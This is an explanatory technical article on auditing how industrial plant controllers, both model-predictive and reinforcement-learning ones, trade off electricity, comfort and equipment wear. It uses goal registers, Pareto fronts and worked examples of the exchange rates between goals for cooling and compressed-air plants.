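# Explaining and auditing how industrial controllers trade off competing goals

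## What a plant controller balances, and who needs the balance explained

An industrial controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a plant and adjusts the plant's equipment in response. A simple one, such as a thermostat, has a single goal. The controllers that now run parts of refineries, greenhouses and large buildings set many quantities at once and serve several conflicting goals.

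In a plant that cools a large building, refrigerating machines called chillers draw heat out of a loop of water, pumps send the cold water round the building, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The owner wants a low electricity bill, comfortable rooms and chillers that last, which means starting them rarely because every start wears the machine. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a plant of this kind and compared it with data from a real one. At low load a single chiller used the least electricity, but above a certain load two chillers together used less than one. A controller that minimizes only electricity use will therefore start the second chiller whenever the load rises above that level and stop it when the load falls back, which could happen many times on a day of broken cloud.

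### The layers of control

Field loops are the lowest level of a plant's control system. In the cooling plant, a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller compares the temperature of the water leaving a chiller with its setpoint, or target. The controller then changes the compressor's speed to close the gap, using a calculation that does not include electricity prices.

A supervisory controller chooses the setpoints for the control loops below it. In the plant Chervonyi and colleagues describe, it can set eight quantities, including the number of chillers running, the temperature of the water leaving them and the flow through the condenser pumps. A building management system traditionally does this by fixed rules, and an optimising or learned controller takes over that job. Chemical plants often add a layer on top, real-time optimisation, which calculates the most economical operating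 point. The supervisory controller then brings the plant to that point, while the loops below respond within seconds, as *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes. The layers must run at clearly different speeds, because they would disturb each other if the upper layer changed a setpoint before the lower one had reached the previous one. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) therefore ties the speed of the coordinating layer to the slowest subsystem beneath it.

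Protection layers act independently of both. A relief valve opens, or a trip stops the compressor, when pressure passes a fixed limit. The trip has its own sensor and its own logic, so it still works when the supervisory controller has failed or has chosen badly, and it weighs nothing against anything. It is easy to confuse with a fallback controller. *Development and Experimental Evaluation of Grey-Box Models* (2019) describes a small laboratory energy plant in which a rule-based controller can run everything if the optimiser fails. That keeps the plant going, but it is ordinary control by another route, and a plant that has it still needs the trip. (Safety standards decide what counts as independent.)

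Plant controllers balance competing goals mostly in the supervisory layer. When an operator sees a valve move, a field loop may be correcting an error, which involves no trade-off, or the supervisory layer may have sent a new setpoint, which usually involves one.

### How an optimising controller decides

Most optimising controllers in process plants use model predictive control (MPC). The controller holds a mathematical model of the plant and, at each step, searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, give the general form:

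$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \Big[\, c_{\text{end}}(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k,u_k) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k,w_k), \quad g(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the plant at step $k$, starting from the measured state, $u_k$ is the action, and $w_k$ is the forecast of outside disturbances such as weather. The model $f$ predicts the next state, $N$ is the prediction horizon, and $g$ collects the limits. The goals enter through the objective, which is the sum of the cost $c$ of each step and a cost $c_{\text{end}}$ on the final state. The controller finds the best sequence of actions but applies only the first. At the next step it measures the state again, moves the horizon forward and re-solves the problem.

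This way of working produces actions that look odd from the control room. In an example from Naagarajan and colleagues, the controller turns on the cooling in a greenhouse that is at 22 °C, even though the upper limit is 25 °C. Strong sun is forecast, and the model predicts that without cooling the greenhouse will reach 28 °C three steps ahead.

Many refineries and petrochemical plants run MPC in two stages. First, a linear program, an optimisation in which all costs and limits are linear, calculates the most economical steady targets. The predictive stage then moves the plant towards them. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, report that industrial systems have tens to hundreds of variables, usually with more variables to keep within limits (controlled variables) than variables the controller can adjust (manipulated variables). The solution of a linear program lies at a corner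 where several limits meet, so a small shift in one limit can move the optimum to a different corner and change the whole strategy.

Such a program can also rank its goals. In the air separation plant of *Shadow operator* (2023), when the controller cannot satisfy every limit at once, it protects the important ones, such as product purity, according to their priority and weight. It cuts the electricity used to compress air only when every limit holds and some freedom remains. Purity and electricity therefore have no ordinary exchange rate, since no saving in electricity can justify breaching the purity limit.

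### How a learned controller decides

Reinforcement learning (RL) reaches a policy by trial, usually in a simulator. At each step the learning program observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule from states to actions, and training adjusts it to raise its value, the expected sum of future rewards. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as

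$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; \pi,\, s_t = s\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Its effect on slow goals is severe. With steps of five minutes and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward an hour away keeps about 89% of its weight and a reward a day away less than 6%. A bearing that fails next spring weighs practically nothing, so if wear is to count at all, the reward has to charge for each chiller start when it happens.

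Chervonyi and colleagues use the base reward $r = 1/(W/\alpha + 1)$, where $W$ is the power the plant draws and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, about 1,000 kW for industrial chillers. The reward has no term for starts, so two policies that draw the same power score the same, even if one starts a chiller twice a day and the other twenty times. Because the reward curve flattens as power rises, saving one kilowatt raises the reward four times as much at 1,000 kW as at 3,000 kW. A fixed penalty for a warm room is therefore worth four times as many kilowatts at the higher load, whether or not anyone intended it.

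An MPC controller optimises its objective within its limits at every step, and an engineer can read both in the controller. A learned controller is usually optimised before it is installed in the plant. The plant then runs a trained function, often a neural network, and the reward used to train it may remain only in the training code.

### Weights, limits and the Pareto front

Designers usually combine several goals into one objective with a weighted sum, multiplying each goal's measure by a weight and adding the results. For example, *A comparative study of model approximation methods applied to economic MPC* (2021) simulates a chemical plant whose objective rewards ethylbenzene production with a weight of 200 and penalizes heating with a weight of 0.0005, so the controller will accept up to 400,000 more units of heat for one more unit of product. The paper calls this a fair trade-off, but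 nobody can check that from the weights without knowing the units and prices.

Suppose the cooling plant's objective adds penalties of 0.10 per kilowatt-hour, 20 per degree-hour (one degree above the comfort limit for one hour) and 5 per chiller start. Here are four invented policies with their results for one day.

| Policy | Electricity (kWh) | Too warm (degree-hours) | Chiller starts | Weighted cost |
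|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0 | 2 | 1,010 |
| B | 9,000 | 2 | 10 | 990 |
| C | 9,600 | 1 | 6 | 1,010 |
| D | 10,200 | 1 | 4 | 1,060 |

B wins. Raise the charge for a start above 7.50 and A wins instead.

D is worse than A on every goal. One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, so A dominates D, and no sensible weighting of the goals could rank D above A. None of A, B and C dominates another, so these three form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no goal can improve without another getting worse.

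C is on the front, but no choice of positive weights gives it the lowest weighted sum. It matches the average of A and B in warmth and starts and uses 100 kWh more. Hayes and colleagues explain that, in general, a weighted sum reaches only part of the front, the part they call the convex hull. This is no loss if only long-run averages matter, because running A and B on alternate days beats C. But an owner who wants no single day with ten starts may well prefer C, and cannot get it by adjusting the weights.

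A controller's limits can be hard constraints, which its calculation may not break, or soft constraints, which it may break at a penalty. *Model Predictive Control Tuning by Monte Carlo Simulation and Controller Matching* (2022) shows a common arrangement, with hard limits on what the controller sets and soft limits on what the plant does in response. Each soft limit has a slack variable that measures the breach, and the objective penalizes the slack. A controller can always keep a valve between shut and open, but a heatwave may push a room past its temperature limit whatever the chillers do. If that limit were hard, the calculation would have no solution. The drawback is that a soft limit becomes one more weighted goal, even if the operating manual calls it a limit.

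RL researchers use the same words more loosely. Chervonyi and colleagues call a constraint hard when breaking it ends the training episode. This discourages breaches during training but does not stop the finished policy from committing one, so an auditor who finds "hard constraint" in a learned controller's documents should ask which meaning applies.

### Three readers, three questions

The operator on shift wants to know why the controller is taking a particular action now. Siang and O'Connor give a refinery example, "why is the LP cutting feed rate?", and report that plant staff often have to search large static tables for the answer. Operators who do not find one may switch off the whole controller. An audit addresses the operator's question by explaining single decisions, and later tests with operators whether the explanations help.

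The engineer who tunes the controller needs to know what would change its action, which might be a looser limit, a different weight or a corrected forecast. Calculating exchange rates between goals gives part of the answer. Explaining single decisions shows which limits or forecasts mattered, and comparing alternative policies shows how a new set of weights would affect the whole plant.

The auditor asks whether the controller's balance is the one that was approved. Hayes and colleagues explain why it often is not. An engineer typically writes a reward, watches what the policy does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. This means guessing both what the people responsible prefer and how the weights will affect behaviour, and doubling a weight does not necessarily double its effect. Their wind turbine example is close to the chiller's case. Producing more power causes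 more fatigue in the components, and the link between control actions and maintenance cost is poorly understood, yet the weights are commonly based on operators' expertise. Hayes and colleagues would rather show the people responsible a range of policies and let them choose. That requires somebody with the authority to choose, and in some plants nobody ever approved a balance. The auditor therefore starts by listing the goals and limits, then compares the controller with them when searching for a wrongly specified objective, and keeps the comparison in the audit record.

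### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose the controller starts the second chiller at two in the afternoon. There are three ways to explain the decision. One is to name the inputs that contributed most, here the outdoor temperature and the building's load. Another is to give the expected consequences: without the start, the rooms would pass the comfort limit by four o'clock. The third is to show how the goals were traded off. At the charges used above, the start adds a charge of 5 and the extra electricity adds 8, but together they avoid a charge of 30 for 1.5 degree-hours of warmth.

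In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed work up to 2024 and counted 54 methods that explain a learned action by its inputs, the features of the state, and 31 that explain it by expected outcomes. Saulières includes explanations by reward in the outcome group, but they make up only ten of the 31. Eight of those ten use reward decomposition, which splits the predicted return by goal. Separating goals from consequences is useful for plant controllers because an operator can accept the prediction about the rooms and still dispute the 30.

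Researchers continue to publish methods that explain a controller's actions by its inputs. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, approximate a controller with if-then rules and score how much each system state contributed to the action. They tested it on an inverted pendulum and a small wheeled robot, both very different from a refinery. Such scores are useful to an engineer who suspects that a faulty sensor is driving the decisions, but less useful to operators. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) argues that SHAP and LIME, the two standard scoring methods, give results that data scientists can interpret but factory operators can rarely act on, though its main example is a dashboard of workers' fatigue rather than a process controller. Naagarajan and colleagues stress a further problem with applying these methods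 to MPC. The methods typically attribute an action to the current state, but in the greenhouse at 22 °C, nothing in the current state calls for cooling. Adding the forecast to the inputs would let a method identify the sun as a cause, but the explanation would still omit the 25 °C limit, which is why the sun matters.

Consequences supply that reason, and shadow prices, which measure how much the objective would improve if a binding limit were slightly relaxed, begin to connect it to the goals. A single score does not make that connection. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a robot's controller why it did not swerve to avoid a vase and learning that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. The number may be faithful to the controller's calculation, but it does not show whether the controller misjudged the risks or gave them the wrong weight. An auditor has to tell those two errors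 apart, and input scores cannot do that either. Two controllers with very different penalties for starting a chiller may both respond mainly to the outdoor temperature, so their input scores could look much the same.

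## Listing the goals and limits the controller should respect

An audit starts with a goal register, a table with one row for every goal or limit that the people responsible for the plant want the controller to respect. The auditor draws it up from contracts, operating manuals, maintenance records and interviews, before anyone reads the controller's code. An auditor who reads the code first will tend to list the goals found there and miss any that the designers forgot.

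### What a row records

Each row gives the physical quantity and its unit, the time scale on which it matters, the instrument that measures it, the acceptable range, and the owner, the person entitled to change that range. The last column records where the goal appears in the controller and stays empty until someone reads the code. The entry may be a weighted term, a hard or soft constraint, a place in a priority order, or an action mask, a rule that removes certain actions before a learned controller chooses among the rest. Some goals appear in several of these places and some in none.

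*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a research factory's heating network. The network is supplied by a boiler, storage tanks and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make both heat and electricity. The researchers judge the controller on operating cost, security of supply, energy efficiency, wear and carbon dioxide emissions. The reward measures gas, electricity and maintenance in money, and includes weighted penalties for temperature deviations and switch-ons. An action mask keeps a combined heat and power unit running for at least three hours once it has started. The reward has no term for efficiency or emissions, so they improve only when saving money also improves them. In a three-day test on the real network, efficiency was 72.4%, compared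 with 74.7% under the existing rule-based controller, although the simulation had predicted an improvement.

The meaning of a goal can depend on which sensor measures it. Lademann and colleagues measure security of supply at the top of the buffer tank, where the target during production is 70 °C. The fallback that returns control to fixed rules uses the temperature in the middle of the tank and triggers only below 45 °C or above 85 °C. Water at the top can therefore stay below its target for hours without triggering the fallback.

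Sensors also drift. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested BCOOLER, a learned controller for chiller plants, at two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. At times a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues list this among its improvements on the old controller, but it is harmless only if the main sensor is accurate. The register should therefore name the sensor used to check each limit and give the date of its last calibration.

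A goal's time scale helps show whether the controller can represent it. BCOOLER's model predicts 15 minutes ahead, which is long enough for water flow because a pump reaches a new flow within about five minutes. Sharing running hours fairly between chillers takes weeks, and Luo and colleagues did not let BCOOLER control the order in which chillers start.

The acceptable range usually needs more than one number. In their simulator, Chervonyi and colleagues store four numbers for each limited quantity, an upper and a lower soft limit and a hard limit at or beyond each. Lower energy use is not always better. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a learned controller for a hotel's chilled-water valves, which so far only logs its recommendations. They penalize energy use above a target but give no credit for going below it. A controller could earn such credit by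 keeping the valve shut while the rooms heated up.

### Measuring service quality

"Keep the rooms comfortable" can go into the register once somebody has agreed on a temperature band, say 21 to 25 °C, and on a way to add up departures from it. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, use Kelvin-hours, which are the same as the degree-hours in the earlier example. For a step that lasts $\Delta t$ hours, the violation is

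$$v = \max(0,\; T_{\text{low}}-y,\; y-T_{\text{high}})\,\Delta t$$

where $y$ is the room temperature and $T_{\text{low}}$ and $T_{\text{high}}$ are the edges of the band. Two hours at 26 °C count as 2 degree-hours and two hours at 30 °C count as 10. A simpler measure, the share of time outside the band, would score them the same.

A degree-hour budget can still allow a short period of severe discomfort. Shi and Jones express a budget as an average per step, and 0.02 degree-hours per 15-minute step comes to about 1.9 a day. A room can use that up by being one degree too warm for nearly two hours or four degrees too warm for about half an hour. The register should therefore also set a maximum deviation in degrees. It should treat rooms or zones separately too, because a total for the whole building can hide large differences between them. In a simulation of a two-zone building, Shi and Jones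 found zone-level reductions in degree-hours of between 9.4% and 64.3% against the default controller.

Most optimising controllers use a weighted soft constraint instead of a degree-hour limit. Shi and Jones point out that the same weight can produce different degree-hours in different weather, buildings and equipment, so an auditor cannot tell from the weight in the code whether the controller meets the limit in the register.

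Shi and Jones make the budget an input to the controller, which keeps a running total. After each step, it adds the budget and subtracts the measured violation. A surplus lets the controller widen the temperature band, up to a set maximum, and a deficit removes the widening. In a one-zone simulation with a budget of 0.005 degree-hours per step, this used 31.9% less energy than the default controller and caused 36.2% fewer degree-hours of violation. In three six-day tests in an occupied home, the average violation stayed close to the budget or below it. Because the total never resets, a long mild spell could build up a surplus that allows a long run of slightly warm days. An owner who would object to that should put an averaging period in the time-scale column.

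For water, steam or compressed air, a comparable measure is minutes below a minimum pressure. It counts a slight dip the same as a collapse, and it depends on how often the instrument takes readings. BCOOLER's data came at five-minute intervals, so a two-minute dip could fall between readings.

### Measuring wear

Wear is hard to measure directly while a machine runs, so the register lists substitutes. The simplest is the number of starts per day, which the auditor can count from the machine's on/off signal.

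The best-known estimates of start costs are for power plants. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) published lower-bound costs for starting and ramping fossil-fuel plants, which the engineering firm Intertek APTECH had compiled. A later update for WECC, the body responsible for grid reliability in western North America, distinguished between hot, warm and cold starts. EPRI Journal's *Understanding the Price of Flexible Operations* gives an example in which a hot start costs $41,000 in fuel and potential damage and a cold start costs $96,000, though a hot start may do more damage to particular components. These figures don't apply to chillers, so a chiller's owner would have to estimate the cost of a start from the plant's own repair records.

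A count of starts also doesn't show how long the machine runs each time. Lademann and colleagues use the mean running time per start, which the manufacturer says should be at least three hours. In simulation, the mean was 4.4 hours under the learned controller and 15.6 hours under the existing rules. Both meet the minimum, but for the same total running time the learned controller would start the units more than three times as often. The mean also doesn't show how evenly the units are used. The learned controller never ran the second unit, so the first took all the wear.

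The usual measure for valves is travel, the sum of all movements. A valve that shifts back and forth by 1% of its range every five minutes travels 288% in a day, nearly three full strokes. Travel does not distinguish this jitter from three useful strokes, although the jitter rubs the same short stretch of the seal. In the hotel controller, Ali and colleagues use a reward that penalizes each movement in proportion to its size. Fixed rules outside the learned policy also cap movements at 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle and suppress very small ones, so an auditor who found only the penalty would underestimate the protection.

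Metal parts also crack under repeated loading, so the auditor needs to know the size of each load cycle as well as the number of cycles. The most popular way to count the cycles in a load history is rainflow counting, according to *Fatigue Estimation Methods Comparison for Wind Turbine Control* (2014). It pairs each peak with a trough. The method finds the lowest load between the peak and the last time the load was higher, and the lowest load between the peak and the next time it is higher. If the load is never higher on one side, the search runs to that end of the record. The higher of the two lows is the trough, and its distance from the peak is the range of the cycle.

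Suppose a pipe warms from 20 to 60 °C, cools to 50, warms to 80 and cools to 20 again. The peak at 60 pairs with the dip to 50, which makes a cycle of 10 degrees. The peak at 80 pairs with 20, which makes a cycle of 60. Measuring each rise separately would give 40 and 30, and the full climb of 60 would be missing. *Online estimation of driving events and fatigue damage on vehicles* (2016) then adds up the damage as

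$$D = \alpha \sum_i h_i^{\beta}$$

where $h_i$ is the range of cycle $i$, $\alpha$ is a constant for the part, and $\beta$ is 3 for the growth of a crack or often 5 where the forming of new cracks dominates. The cycle of 60 degrees does as much damage as 216 cycles of 10 degrees if $\beta$ is 3, and as much as 7,776 if it is 5. The estimate therefore depends heavily on an exponent that somebody has to choose. The sum also ignores the order of the cycles and any damage from other causes. NREL notes that how soon cycling harms a power plant depends partly on how much creep, the slow deformation of hot metal under load, is already there.

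### Writing the limits for BCOOLER

Luo and colleagues describe how they listed the limits BCOOLER had to respect. Its reward is only the negative of the energy used, so every other goal had to become a limit. The team considered penalties instead, but found it very hard to get anyone to name specific values for them. Working with the facility managers and Trane, which supplied the building management system, the team settled on 59 limits on actions and 24 on observations, which are quantities such as water temperature that follow from the actions.

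At each step the program generates up to 100,000 candidate actions that respect the limits on actions. It then predicts how each candidate would affect the 24 observed quantities that have limits, adds a margin for uncertainty in the predictions, and discards any candidate predicted to break a limit. It usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. The chosen action is therefore certain to respect the limits on actions, but it may break a limit on observations if a prediction is wrong. Both kinds of limit look like hard constraints in the code, so the register should list them separately.

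Some of the limits were not single numbers. Luo and colleagues print one of them:

$$t_1 \le \min\Big(h_3,\; 3+\max\big(h_1,\; \min\big(l_1,\; l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\big)\big)\Big)$$

Here $t_1$ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are measurements and values chosen by the facility manager, which may change over time. If $h_1$ is lower than $l_1$, the limit falls from $l_1+3$ to $h_1+3$ as $o_1$ rises from $l_2$ to $h_2$, and it never exceeds $h_3$. A single fixed number in this row of the register would therefore be correct only some of the time.

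The managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. An auditor can therefore bring logs of real days to the interview and ask which hours were unacceptable and why.

With the first list of limits, BCOOLER had no action to recommend in some control steps, because together the limits ruled out every candidate. Limits that are reasonable individually can conflict. For example, one rule might require two pumps whenever two chillers run, another might require at least 100 litres per second through each pump, and a third might cap the total flow at 180 litres per second. With two chillers running, no action satisfies all three. When this happened to BCOOLER, control went back to the existing rule-based controller, and the team worked out with Trane which limits conflicted.

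Other limits were too tight. The team regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with the existing controller's, and several times found that the existing controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if allowed. Some limits on observations were so tight that both controllers broke them. Trane and the team then relaxed the limits.

An auditor can run the same check before a new controller is installed, by testing every draft limit against a year of the old controller's data. If the old controller broke a limit every week, either the limit is wrong or it was never enforced. The data cannot show which, so the owner of the limit has to decide. The owner should also approve every later change in writing, because relaxing a limit gives the optimiser more room to save energy, and the people who want the saving are often the ones who propose the change.

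### When the goals form a priority order

Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, trained a controller to set the flow of water through four chillers that serve nine buildings at an Australian university. They write its reward as a weighted sum, $r_t=\sum_c \lambda_c r_{c,t}$, in which only one weight $\lambda_c$ is nonzero at any step. If any limits are broken, the reward is the penalty for whichever comes first in a fixed order. Power consumption comes last in that order, so saving electricity improves the reward only when the hard constraints hold.

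A reader who looks only for weights will miss the order of the goals. Suppose the code has a weight of 10 on the temperature of the water returning to the chillers and a weight of 1 on power (both invented). These weights never apply in the same step, so they don't mean that the controller gives up ten units of power to correct one degree. The return temperature has to stay between 6.56 and 14 °C. At 15 °C, saving power doesn't affect the reward, and at 13 °C, cooling the water further earns nothing from the temperature weight. The register should give the goal's place in the order and leave the weight out.

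The ranking is also absolute only within a single step. Training maximizes the sum of rewards over many steps, so enough reward later can outweigh a penalty now. The ranking shaped only the policy's training, so it does not constrain each decision as the air separation plant's ranking does.

The ranking may not match the university's priorities. Musgrave and colleagues treated two limits as hard, the return temperature and the match between cooling supplied and cooling demanded, because these had proved the hardest to satisfy in experiments. That is a sensible reason when training a controller, but the difficulty of meeting a limit is little guide to how serious a breach would be. They treated other limits as soft, including the rule that a running chiller should deliver at least 20% of its capacity, along with the goal of avoiding frequent switching. Over a two-month evaluation, the controller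 used 28% less electricity than the existing rules did, but it went below the 20% limit more often, for short periods when the buildings needed very little cooling. The people who maintain the chillers should judge whether that is acceptable.

### A register for a cooling plant

Here is an invented register for the cooling plant of the earlier example, now with a learned controller whose reward uses the same charges.

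| Goal | Measure | Time scale | Instrument | Owner | Acceptable range | Place in the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low electricity use | kWh | Month | Plant power meter | Energy manager | Up to 300,000 | Weighted term, 0.10 per kWh |
| Comfortable rooms | Degree-hours outside 21–25 °C, worst room | Day | Room sensors | Building manager | Up to 2, and never more than 2 °C outside | Soft constraint, 20 per degree-hour above 25 °C |
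| Enough water on the top floor | Minutes below 85 kPa | Day | Top-floor differential pressure sensor, read every 10 seconds | Chief engineer | Up to 5 | Action mask on low pump setpoints |
| Few chiller starts | Starts, all chillers | Day | Chiller on/off signals | Maintenance manager | Up to 6 | Weighted term, 5 per start |
| Little valve movement | Full strokes per valve | Week | Valve position feedback | Maintenance manager | Up to 40 | Hard constraint, 10 percentage points per step |
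| Even use of chillers | Difference in running hours | Quarter | Hour meters | Maintenance manager | Up to 200 | Nowhere |

Several mismatches can be found before the controller runs. There is no charge for rooms colder than 21 °C. The mask keeps the pump's setpoint up, but the pressure on the top floor also depends on which valves are open. Policy B had the lowest total charge of the four policies compared earlier, with ten starts a day, so a charge of 5 does not keep the plant within the maintenance manager's limit of six.

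No reward term or rule represents the goal of using the chillers evenly. If one chiller is slightly more efficient, a controller that saves electricity will tend to start it first, and the other may stand idle for months. The maintenance manager could ask for a new reward term or have a fixed rule outside the controller rotate the chillers. In the second case, the register would name the rule in its last column.

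## Calculating the exchange rates between goals

The last column of the goal register often contains a weight, such as 10 for electricity or 1 for starts. A weight alone does not show how much of one goal the controller will give up for another. To calculate that exchange rate, the auditor also needs the scale and unit of every term.

### From weights to prices

Designers usually scale the terms of an objective so that a goal measured in thousands of kilowatt-hours does not swamp one measured in single starts. For example, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, model planning decisions at the chemical company Dow with an objective in which every cost has both a weight and a scaling factor calculated beforehand. Suppose a controller divides each measure $f_i$ by a range $s_i$ and multiplies the result by a weight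 $w_i$:

$$J=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{f_i}{s_i}$$

One more unit of goal $j$ adds $w_j/s_j$ to the objective, and one more euro of electricity adds $w_e/s_e$. The price of goal $j$ in euros is therefore

$$p_j=\frac{w_j/s_j}{w_e/s_e}$$

In an invented example, a controller runs several compressors that supply air to a factory's tools and valves. Its objective has a weight of 10 on the daily electricity cost, 2 on minutes of low pressure and 1 on compressor starts. The designer divided the electricity cost by €100, low pressure by 10 minutes and starts by 100 before applying these weights, so they don't mean that electricity matters ten times as much as starts. One euro adds 0.1 to the objective, one minute of low pressure adds 0.2 and one start adds 0.01. The controller will therefore spend up to €2 on electricity to avoid a minute of low pressure and up to €0.10 to avoid a start.

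Now suppose another engineer divides starts by 50 instead of 100. The price of a start doubles to €0.20, although all three weights are the same as before. A weight of 10 therefore means nothing until the reader knows the range of its term, and the register should record the price as well as the weight. If the software recalculates the ranges from recent data, the prices can change without anyone touching a weight. (Many scaling schemes also subtract a minimum from each measure. This doesn't affect the prices, because it changes the total by the same amount for every policy.)

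The formula works for terms that grow in proportion to the goal. Many controllers penalize the square of an error instead, so the exchange rate depends on how large the error already is. If the penalty is the square of the error in degrees, going from 3 to 4 degrees off target adds seven times as much to the penalty as going from 0 to 1. The auditor should report this kind of exchange rate with the operating point where it applies.

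Exchange rates can also be hidden inside what looks like a single goal. Kotecha, Bloor and colleagues (2025), in *MORL4PC*, trained a set of policies for a simulated chemical reactor, so that operators can choose how to balance accurate control of a concentration against cost. The cost in each step is

$$\alpha\,(T_c-T)^2+\beta\,\mathbb{I}(\text{shutdown})$$

where $T_c$ is the temperature of the cooling water, $T$ is the temperature of the reactor, and the last factor is 1 if an emergency shutdown occurs and 0 otherwise. One shutdown costs as much as $\beta/\alpha$ squared degrees. If $\alpha$ were 0.01 and $\beta$ were 100 (invented values), a shutdown would cost as much as 100 steps with a gap of 10 degrees, or 25 steps with a gap of 20. The designer sets this ratio before training, so operators cannot change it by picking a different policy from the set.

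### Four policies for a compressed-air station

Suppose the engineer at the compressed-air station can choose from four policies. The table shows their results for one day. The last three columns give the total cost at three prices per start, with the price of low pressure fixed at €2 a minute.

| Policy | Electricity (€) | Low pressure (min) | Starts | Cost without starts (€) | Total at €0.10 a start | Total at €0.20 | Total at €0.50 |
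|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 | 12 | 300 | 301.20 | 302.40 | 306.00 |
| B | 285 | 4 | 30 | 293 | 296.00 | 299.00 | 308.00 |
| C | 276 | 5 | 90 | 286 | 295.00 | 304.00 | 331.00 |
| D | 282 | 5 | 45 | 292 | 296.50 | 301.00 | 314.50 |

C is cheapest at a price of €0.10 per start, B at €0.20 and A at €0.50. The price at which the choice switches between two options is the difference in their costs without starts, divided by the difference in their number of starts. C costs €7 less than B before starts are priced in, but makes 60 more of them, so the two are equal at 7/60, or about €0.117 per start. B costs €7 less than A on the same basis and makes 18 more starts, so they are equal at 7/18, or about €0.389. C is cheapest below €0.117, B between €0.117 and €0.389, and A above that.

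When the engineer changed the range for starts from 100 to 50, the price of each start rose from €0.10 to €0.20, which is past a switch point. The controller would switch from C to B, and the compressors would start 30 times a day instead of 90.

### Why switch points matter more than weights

The policy stays the same at every price between two switch points. For example, the controller chooses B at both €0.13 and €0.38. But raising the price from €0.11 to €0.12 cuts the number of starts by two thirds.

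This makes it easier to ask people for prices. Suppose the parts that wear out with each start cost €3,000 to replace. If they last 20,000 starts, each start costs €0.15, but the maintenance manager may be very unsure of that lifetime. Any lifetime between about 7,700 and 25,700 starts gives a price in B's range, so the manager only needs to say whether the true figure is likely to be within those limits. If it could well be 30,000, the choice between B and C is open, and the repair records would be worth a closer look.

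Learned controllers can be just as sensitive. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) warns that a small change in the weights can produce a drastically different policy after retraining. It also cites earlier research in which the ranking of reward functions by performance changed almost completely with the training algorithm and its settings. A learned controller's switch points may therefore move when the vendor changes the training method, even if the reward stays the same, so they need to be recalculated.

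An engineer who tunes by trial and error usually doesn't find the switch points. Hayes and colleagues point out that trial and error tests only a few of the possible weightings, so an acceptable result may be far from the best one. Their example is a wet clutch (one that runs in oil), which a controller has to engage quickly and smoothly. One team trained the controller with a single reward and got acceptable results. Later researchers tried several ways of combining the two goals and found better policies. For the compressed-air station, the equivalent is to raise the penalty for a start in steps, from zero to well above any plausible value, and record where the policy changes.

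### A compromise that no start price selects

D is never the cheapest policy in the table, and no other start price would make it so, because it is cheaper than C only above €0.133 per start and cheaper than B only below €0.067. It comes closest at the switch point of €0.117, where it costs €297.25 and B and C each cost €296.50. Yet none of the other policies dominates D, since B has a higher electricity bill and C has twice as many starts.

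The earlier cooling plant had a policy like this, and the reason is the same. At a price of €0.117, running B on three days and C on the fourth averages the same number of starts as D and costs €0.75 a day less, but the compressors start 90 times on the fourth day.

An owner could have good reasons to prefer D. Perhaps the motors can easily handle 45 starts a day but overheat at 90. Then the starts between 30 and 45 do little harm, and those above 45 do a lot. The weighted sum can't represent this difference because it penalizes every start equally.

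Hayes and colleagues describe the general problem that many RL methods cannot directly use non-linear preferences, where the value of one more unit depends on how many there have been already. This is because the methods need a total that is the sum of the rewards in each step. A charge that begins with the 46th start of the day depends on the previous 45, so the controller would need the day's count of starts among its inputs to learn from it.

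An auditor should watch for another way to get D. If low pressure is priced below €1 a minute, some start prices select D. At €0.50 a minute and €0.15 a start, for example, D costs €291.25 and B costs €291.50. An engineer who likes how D behaves might tune the weights until the controller selects it, and so price low pressure at a quarter of what the owner thinks it costs. The station would run well enough until a change, such as a new tariff, led the controller to accept far more low pressure than the owner wanted.

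### The price of a cap

A simpler way to get D is to limit the compressors to 45 starts a day and remove the price on starts. This limit rules out C, and D is the cheapest remaining option, at €292.

Raising the cap from 45 to 90 would allow C, which saves €6 a day compared with D but adds 45 starts. Keeping the cap at 45 therefore implies a price of about €0.13 for each start avoided. Lowering the cap to 30 would select B, which costs €1 more than D and avoids 15 starts, or about €0.07 for each.

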